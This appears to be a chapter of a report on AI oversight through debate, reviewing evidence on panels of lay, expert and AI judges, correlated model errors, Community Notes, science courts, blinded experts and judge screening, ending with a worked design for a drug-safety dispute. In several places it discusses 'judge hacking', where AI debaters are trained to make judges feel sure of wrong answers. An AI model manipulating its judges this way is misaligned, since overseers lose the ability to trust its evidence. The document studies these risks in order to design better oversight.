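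Carro and colleagues simulated panels by sorting people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. They then calculated each group's decision, either by simple majority or by giving more weight to confident judges. Accuracy rose 19.4 points from before the debate to after it under both methods (p = 0.028), and the weighted vote reached the highest accuracy in the study, 65.3%.

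That gain shows the effect of the debate, not of adding judges. Individual judges pooled from the debate and human discussion experiments were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A simple majority was right in 45 of the 72 groups, about one point better, and a weighted vote was right in 47, about four points better, so the two methods differed by only two groups. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges that accurate should reach about 67%.

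The judges' general beliefs had a much larger effect. Groups in which most members had started with a true general belief were right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 42% for groups in which most had started with a false one. The gap was smaller for single judges in the debate experiment, at 70% and 44%. The jury theorem predicts that groups will widen the gap when judges on one side are right more than half the time and judges on the other are right less than half the time.

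In the discussion experiment, groups of two to four people talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes after each had read the debate. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy didn't improve, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person instead talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose by 3 points, which was not significant.

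Discussion helped in other studies, so this result may depend on what the group has already heard. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which a minute of discussion in small groups improved collective estimates. In a mock-jury study described earlier, the least educated jurors learned most from talking to the others. But Carro and colleagues' judges were all non-experts who had just read the same debate, so they may have had little to teach one another.

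Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are more often right, as they were here. Among the pooled judges, those who reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time. The consultancy judges' rising confidence suggests that this may not last, especially if training teaches debaters to make judges feel sure of a wrong answer. Organisers could instead base the weights on each judge's record on questions with known answers, though a debater might still find questions that the judges with the best records get wrong.

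### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap, so a developer could put dozens of them on a panel. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct.

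Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For these nine judges, φ was 0.39 and n_eff was 2.2. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above about 2.6. In the worked example with misleading questions, the correlation is about 0.30, so the seven judges there are worth about 2.5 independent votes.

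The majority vote of Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

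*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, but used three times as much computation. Groups of judges that debated each other never did better than their strongest member.

People's errors may be less alike than those of AI models. Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective independent votes for human annotators, about twice the figure for the models. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most people gave, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't detect the mistakes that judge hacking exploits.

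Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three and seven AI judges on their debates. The models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers used prompts to give some judges true general beliefs and others false ones. On each panel, one group outnumbered the other by one judge. The majority held false beliefs on half of the panels, which is why average accuracy was often close to 50%.

Panel size made no significant difference. When the judges took a majority vote, accuracy was 56.3% with seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.8% with three. When they discussed the debate, accuracy was 48.1% with seven copies and 50.0% with three.

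More diverse panels did gain from discussion. Carro and colleagues assembled them from five different models and gave each judge an imaginary background, such as a religion and a political party. With seven judges, discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The diverse panels were already more accurate before discussion, so comparing the changes in accuracy is fairer than comparing the final scores.

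Conformity was part of the problem with uniform panels. In panels of three copies, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave way, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Accuracy fell most in panels where most judges held a true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%, partly because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong.

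Minority judges with true beliefs also tended to give up correct answers more often than those with false beliefs adopted them. In uniform panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed in diverse panels of seven, where the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved judges towards the truth. The difference between uniform and diverse panels was clear with seven judges but not with three (p = 0.21).

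Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and imaginary backgrounds, so either might explain the improvement. The study did not test voting on diverse panels. The prompts told judges to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and some judges may simply have followed one instruction over the other. The debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained against these panels, so the results show average performance, not resistance to judge hacking.

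Errors might be more independent on a panel that mixes people and AI judges than on an all-human or all-AI panel. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed crowds outperformed both all-human and all-AI ones. In Carro and colleagues' own study, mixed discussions did not help people significantly more than discussions among people, but each mixed group was small, with one person and two AI models.

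### Politically balanced crowds

The most encouraging evidence for lay panels comes from fact-checking. Allen and colleagues' *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021) compared 1,128 Americans with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The professionals researched each article, while the laypeople read only its headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

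Political balance helps here because Democrats and Republicans are likely to make opposite mistakes about many political stories. Such lay panels could also win public support, since Americans accept large, tested lay juries about as readily as experts. But the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, so a panel can match them without always being right. Readers could also pick up useful clues from the headlines, such as an implausible claim, and nobody had trained the articles' writers to fool these readers. A technical claim written to win a lay panel's approval would be much harder to judge.

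Community Notes, a system on the social network X, doesn't simply count votes. Users write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. In its basic form, it predicts user u's rating of note n as

r = m + a_u + b_n + f_u f_n

where m is the average rating, a_u is how generous the user is and f_u is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints that the system works out from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the term f_u f_n explains its high ratings. The score b_n, which decides whether the note appears, is high only if the note's popularity goes beyond what viewpoint can explain.

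Suppose each of two political camps approves 80% of sound notes, 70% of misleading notes that favour its own side and 10% of misleading notes that favour the other. If a note needs approval from both camps and they judge independently, 64% of sound notes appear but only 7% of misleading notes that favour one side. A misleading note that appeals equally to both camps, with a 70% chance of approval from each, still appears 49% of the time. Requiring approval from both camps therefore filters out partisan errors much better than shared ones, but it also blocks over a third of sound notes.

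The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, found in 2025 that more than 90% of Community Notes were never published, though many may have deserved to be. Community Notes also depends on experts more than its design suggests, because the crowd decides which notes to show but professionals have often done the research behind them. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein and colleagues found that notes cited fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier research had reported.

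An AI oversight scheme could use a similar rule and approve a system only if groups of judges who usually disagree all accept the evidence that it is safe. Disagreement would delay the system, which may be better than wrongly approving it. In training, developers could discard questions on which the groups disagree, but the model would get no feedback on them.

### When diversity can replace expertise

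A diverse panel of lay judges can replace an expert when the typical judge, after hearing the arguments, is more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges make different mistakes. Checking whether a quotation supports a claim may be a task that meets both conditions. If their errors were independent, about 41 judges who were each right 60% of the time would together match one expert who was right 90% of the time. But if the lay judges shared a misconception that misled most of them on more than 10% of the questions, even a very large panel would not match the expert.

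A diverse panel can also succeed when each member knows part of the answer. In the arthritis dispute, a statistician might notice a misused test and a nurse might know which patients usually take the drug. Voting alone won't combine what they know, so the members have to talk. It's better if they record their own verdicts first, so that organisers can see who changed their mind.

Mixing judges helps more with bias than with ignorance, because diversity can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If no member knows how long a trial must run to detect heart attacks, people of every age, party and profession may accept a trial that looks convincing but is too short.

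Organisers who test a panel on questions with known answers should count how often most members choose the same wrong answer, and include questions that a trained debater has selected to fool the panel. Where most members fail together, the scheme needs expertise, but adding an expert to the panel may not be enough. If one of the seven judges in the earlier example were an expert who was right 90% of the time on the misleading questions, a simple majority vote would still get only 9% of them right, because the other six would usually outvote the expert.

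## Can experts inform the decision while impartial judges make it?

Other panel members can easily outvote a single expert. Experts can instead state and check the facts without voting, while people with no stake in the answer give the verdict. Governments, courts and legal scholars have proposed or tried several versions of this. These arrangements are good at showing what the experts disagree about, but there is little evidence that they make verdicts more accurate. Judges who trust a neutral expert usually end up agreeing with that expert.

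### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later renamed the science court. He meant it for decisions that mix science with politics or morals and can't wait until scientists agree. Governments usually asked advisory committees about such decisions, but Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because their members had often already made up their minds and did not answer to the public, according to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010). He wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges to the proposal.

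Specialists would argue the case, and scientists from neighbouring fields would judge it. The sociologist Allan Mazur had made a similar proposal. Mazur (1993) explains in *The Science Court* that such judges could say whether a given dose of radiation might cause a given number of cancers, but had no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity. A government task force, on which both men served, added a first step in which the two sides would list the facts they agreed on. The court's opinion would then cover the agreed facts, its findings on the disputed ones, and any questions the evidence could not settle.

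The science court came close to a full test. About 250 people attended a conference on the plan in September 1976, and by January 1977, 28 leading scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. Even the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, came to support it. But that January Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on the procedure. Kantrowitz thought that Washington did not want an institution it might not be able to control.

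Critics had attacked nearly every part of the plan. Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions to ask is already a political choice. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably taken a side in it. Others objected that adversarial hearings reward winning more than finding the truth. Some feared that the public would treat the court's opinions as final and that scientists with minority views would lose their funding.

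Kantrowitz hoped that scientists from a neighbouring field would be competent to judge without having taken a side. In the medical school grant competition described earlier, evaluators from more distant fields gave higher scores, probably because they noticed fewer faults. In a science court, an opposing specialist would have a strong incentive to point out such faults to the judges.

Small trials later tested parts of the procedure. In one, Mazur refereed the first stage of a dispute over whether high-voltage power lines endanger health. The scientists on the two sides had been involved in the controversy for three years and testified at the same hearings, but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Two who believed in the hazard listed their factual claims, and their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. After a revision, the opponents generally thought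 the list was much improved. Mazur stopped there, before any judge had heard the case.

From this trial and a few university hearings that Kantrowitz ran, Mazur concluded that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, and that the opponents disagreed about less than they had thought. The existing data could never settle the disputes that remained. He therefore suggested dropping the judges and having a referee publish one list of agreed facts and another of disputed ones. Those lists might be enough for a policymaker, but not for an AI training scheme that needs a verdict. His evidence also comes from a handful of exercises run by supporters of the idea. Still, his finding about the remaining disputes is a good reason to let judges answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

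Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. He quotes similar advice that owners of doubtful patents should avoid expert arbitrators, who would see how weak the patent is, and instead go before a court judge who doesn't know the technology. An AI developer with a weak safety case would have the same reasons to refuse a hearing or ask for lay judges, so the developer should not decide whether to have a hearing or what kind of judge presides.

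### Court-appointed experts

American federal judges can already appoint a neutral expert witness under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Both sides can question the expert and usually have to pay the fee. For *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed all 537 active federal district court judges, and 431 replied. Of those who gave an opinion, 87% thought such experts could help in some types of case. But only 20% of all who replied had ever appointed one, and just over half of those had done so only once.

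Cecil and Willging asked 81 court judges why appointments of experts were so rare. Fifty saw an appointment as an extraordinary step, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which each side is responsible for presenting its own case. Fewer mentioned practical problems, such as finding a neutral expert (14), paying one (14), realising the need too late (13) or not knowing the procedure (11). Those who did appoint experts often found them through personal and professional contacts. This is quick, but it could favour the school of thought those contacts belong to.

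The main danger is that the expert takes over the decision. Cecil and Willging found that the outcome was consistent with the appointed expert's advice in 51 of the 58 cases for which they had an answer. In one of these cases, many workers claimed damages over their working conditions. A court-appointed doctor examined all of them, and the jury followed the doctor's finding on each one, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. One court judge said that to appoint an expert "is to decide the case".

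These figures don't prove that the court judges deferred blindly, since a good expert and a good judge should often agree. Twenty-one of the judges also volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. But if judges nearly always follow the expert, they also adopt the expert's mistakes and biases, and who chooses the expert matters more than who chooses the judge.

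An appointed expert can also help without giving a verdict. In a dispute over whether a planned school for disabled children lay on an earthquake fault, distinguished experts on the two sides contradicted each other. The court judge appointed another expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, so nobody had to rely on the expert's opinion.

### Experts who don't know who is asking

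Experts hired by opposing sides can disagree widely. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites a study of asbestos claims in which radiologists hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time. Radiologists who reviewed the cases for defence lawyers found them 4.5% of the time.

Robertson's *Blind Expertise* (2010) proposed a remedy in which the two sides still initiate the search for experts. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes the steps. A lawyer sends an intermediary the facts of the case and the qualifications the expert should have. The intermediary picks a suitable expert and passes on the file without revealing the client. The expert writes an opinion before learning which side asked for it. The lawyer can then present that opinion in court, or keep it secret and hire an expert in the usual way.

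The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach considered a simpler rule, under which each side would have to disclose how many experts it had consulted. Robertson objects in his reply, *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, that a good lawyer needs to consult only one, because experts have track records. Among doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth, only 21% came close to dividing their work evenly between the two sides. Blinding prevents the lawyer from choosing the expert, and it also keeps the expert from coming to favour the client.

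Letting lawyers hide unfavourable opinions looks like a loophole, but it can make the opinions they do present more informative. Suppose that each side consults one blinded expert, that each expert is wrong 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The side in the right gets a favourable opinion with probability 0.95, and the side in the wrong with probability 0.05. The chance that only the side in the right can present a blinded expert is

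0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

and the chance that only the side in the wrong can do so is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

In the other 9.5% of cases, either both sides can present a blinded expert or neither can. When only one side has a blinded expert, that side is right 361 times out of 362. But if the 5% error rate comes from a mistake that the whole profession shares, both experts will make it, and the only blinded expert in court will support the wrong side in one case out of twenty. A side that presents a blinded opinion must also disclose any others it obtained, which stops it from asking repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants.

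Blinded experts do persuade people. Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. When both sides had ordinary experts, 46% of jurors found negligence. Blinding one side's expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that side. Starting from 46%, that would mean about 63% finding negligence if the patient's expert was blinded, and about 30% if the doctor's expert was.

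But the researchers had written negligent care into the case, so a blinded expert for the doctor moved jurors away from the right verdict about as strongly as one for the patient moved them towards it. In real trials, a blinded expert should take the wrong side less often than a hired one, so it may be sensible for jurors to trust an expert who is labelled as blinded. But the experiment doesn't show that they examined the expert's testimony more closely. The effect may also depend on the type of case. In *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), blinded experts helped the defence in a criminal trial but did not similarly help the prosecution.

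Blinding has other limits. The client's lawyer supplies the file and could slant it. A cardiologist who has warned against the arthritis drug for ten years will still be against it, whoever is asking. In AI safety, where only a few companies build the most capable models, an expert might recognise the company from the evidence.

### Experts who testify together

Lawyers usually question opposing experts one at a time. In concurrent evidence, also called "hot-tubbing", the experts testify together and respond to each other directly. English courts borrowed the method from Australia, tried it in Manchester from 2010 and wrote it into their rules in 2013.

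The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation Since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016) quotes a court judge's account of a dispute over the care of a disabled child. The court drew up a list of topics from the experts' reports and discussions. Three experts took the oath together, and the judge asked each of them the same questions, one topic at a time. They could add to one another's answers before the lawyers questioned them. Evidence that might have filled two days took less than four hours. In another case, about defects in ten properties, a joint session showed that the engineers agreed on so much that the judge had little left to decide.

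According to the law firm Stewarts, the Council concluded that the method improved the quality of expert evidence, saved court time and helped court judges settle disputed issues. Stewarts also says that lawyers had shown little interest in using it voluntarily. Of the experts the Council surveyed, 45% thought the method saved the parties money and 35% thought it did not, according to another law firm, Hill Dickinson. Court judges said they needed more time to prepare.

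Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018), in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, call the evidence for the effectiveness of hearing experts together "largely anecdotal and impressionistic". Much of it comes from specialist courts whose members already know something about the experts' field. A layperson acting as judge might not notice that an expert has avoided a question, or might side with the most fluent speaker. A court judge who found the session helpful could still have reached the wrong decision.

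### What debate keeps and what it loses

Debate already divides the work this way. The AI debaters take the place of the experts, and the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute. The debaters can answer each other directly, like the experts in a joint session.

The judge loses a trusted person who can check the facts. Software could confirm the quotations in the story experiments, but it can't confirm that a twelve-week trial is too short to detect heart attacks. If the debaters agree on the wrong answer to such a question, the judge may never think to ask it.

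Agreement between AI debaters also deserves less trust than agreement between the scientists in Mazur's trial. A debater gains from exposing any falsehood it recognises, but two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. If two specialists each independently miss 10% of false statements, only 1% will get past both. With two copies of the same model, close to 10% could.

Human specialists could make up for some of this by checking the statements the verdict depends on and a random sample of those the debaters agree on. If 5% of the agreed statements are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one false statement. Specialists can check statements without knowing which debater made them or which side they help, so blinding the specialists has almost no downside.

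### Finding and training good judges

The best evidence that skill at judgment can be identified and improved comes from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. The most accurate 2% kept most of their advantage in later years, which luck would not explain. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth.

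Giving many people many questions, scoring their answers and selecting the people who do best should also work for AI oversight, but the forecasters' skill may not carry over. Forecasters could research a question for as long as they liked, and nobody had trained a system to mislead them. They also eventually learned whether they had been right, which judges of AI systems often won't.

Screening takes more questions than organisers might expect. Suppose good candidates are right 80% of the time and mediocre ones 65%. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, about 80% of the good candidates pass, but so do about 25% of the mediocre ones. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 73, the figures are about 97% and 6%.

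Judges who were careful during screening may become careless later, so organisers can hide questions with known answers among the real ones. If one in ten of a judge's 50 weekly cases is a hidden test, the judge will complete 100 tests in 20 weeks. The tests have to look like ordinary cases, and the debaters have to argue them just as hard, or judges will learn to spot them.

The same records show whether judges' confidence is justified. Judges who say they are 90% sure should be right nine times out of ten. If one is right only seven times out of ten at that confidence, the organisers can point this out and, in the meantime, treat that judge's 90% as 70%. This correction holds only for questions like the ones in the test.

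Experts with too strong an interest to serve as judges can still write tests for those who do. They might prepare pairs of studies, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, such as a trial that ended too early. A useful score is the share of sound studies a judge accepts minus the share of flawed ones. It rises when a judge gets better at telling the two apart, but not when the judge becomes equally more sceptical of both. Scoring judges only on the flaws they catch would reward them for rejecting everything.

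An expert could write an answer key that favours their own school of thought. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping only questions that experts from rival schools answer the same way, but judges then get no practice on the questions that divide the field.

### One design for the drug dispute

A health authority has to decide whether to restrict the arthritis drug, and two AI systems debate the evidence. A referee first has them list the factual statements they agree on and the ones they dispute, as Mazur did. The referee then divides the questions among four groups of people.

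| Question | Who answers it | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Is twelve weeks long enough for a trial to detect heart attacks caused by this type of drug? | Three cardiologists whom an intermediary picks at random, and who don't know the drug, its maker or which debater the answer helps | They answer separately, then discuss it together, and the referee reports any remaining split |
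| Are the statements that both debaters accept true? | Other blinded specialists, who check a random sample | The referee sends disputed statements back to the debaters, and one clear falsehood leads to a full check |
| How much does the drug add to the yearly risk of a heart attack? | Five scientists from adjacent fields such as statistics, after hearing the debate and the cardiologists' answer | Each gives probabilities, or answers that the data can't settle it, and the referee publishes the range |
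| How bad is a heart attack compared with a year without pain relief? | A lay panel of 30, balanced between people who take such drugs and people who don't | The panel's median counts, and the referee publishes the spread |

The lay panel answers before it hears the scientists' estimate, so that nobody can adjust the values to get the decision they want.

The adjacent scientists might consider two possibilities, that the drug adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk or that it adds 2 points. If the cardiologists think twelve weeks is too short, a reassuring twelve-week trial counts for little, and the scientists give the higher figure a probability of 30%. The expected added risk is then

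0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.74 percentage points

If the cardiologists think twelve weeks is long enough, the scientists lower that probability to 15%, and the expected added risk falls to 0.47 points.

If the lay panel thinks a heart attack is 100 times as bad as a year of pain relief is good, it would accept an added heart attack risk of up to 1 percentage point. The drug then stays on the market whichever cardiologists are right. If the panel's ratio is 200, the limit is 0.5 percentage points, and the decision depends entirely on the cardiologists' estimates. The authority should then consult more cardiologists or, as with the school and the earthquake fault, order a test that could settle the question.

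The design could still fail in several ways. Casper's objection applies to the referee, who decides what to ask. If the list covers only heart attacks, nobody will consider strokes, or what patients would take instead of the drug. The debaters and the lay panel should therefore be able to add questions. Blinding may fail if the cardiologists recognise the drug from the trial's details, and it does not correct a mistake that most cardiologists make. The adjacent scientists may defer to the cardiologists on more than the one question the cardiologists were asked, as courts seem to do with experts they appoint. The referee can limit this by passing on only the cardiologists' answer and their reasons for it.

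Errors also accumulate. If a decision depends on five answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time.

The design uses around 40 people for a single decision, so a developer that needs thousands of verdicts for training could not use it for every one. The developer could instead put a small random sample of cases through the full procedure and count how often its ordinary judges had reached a different verdict.
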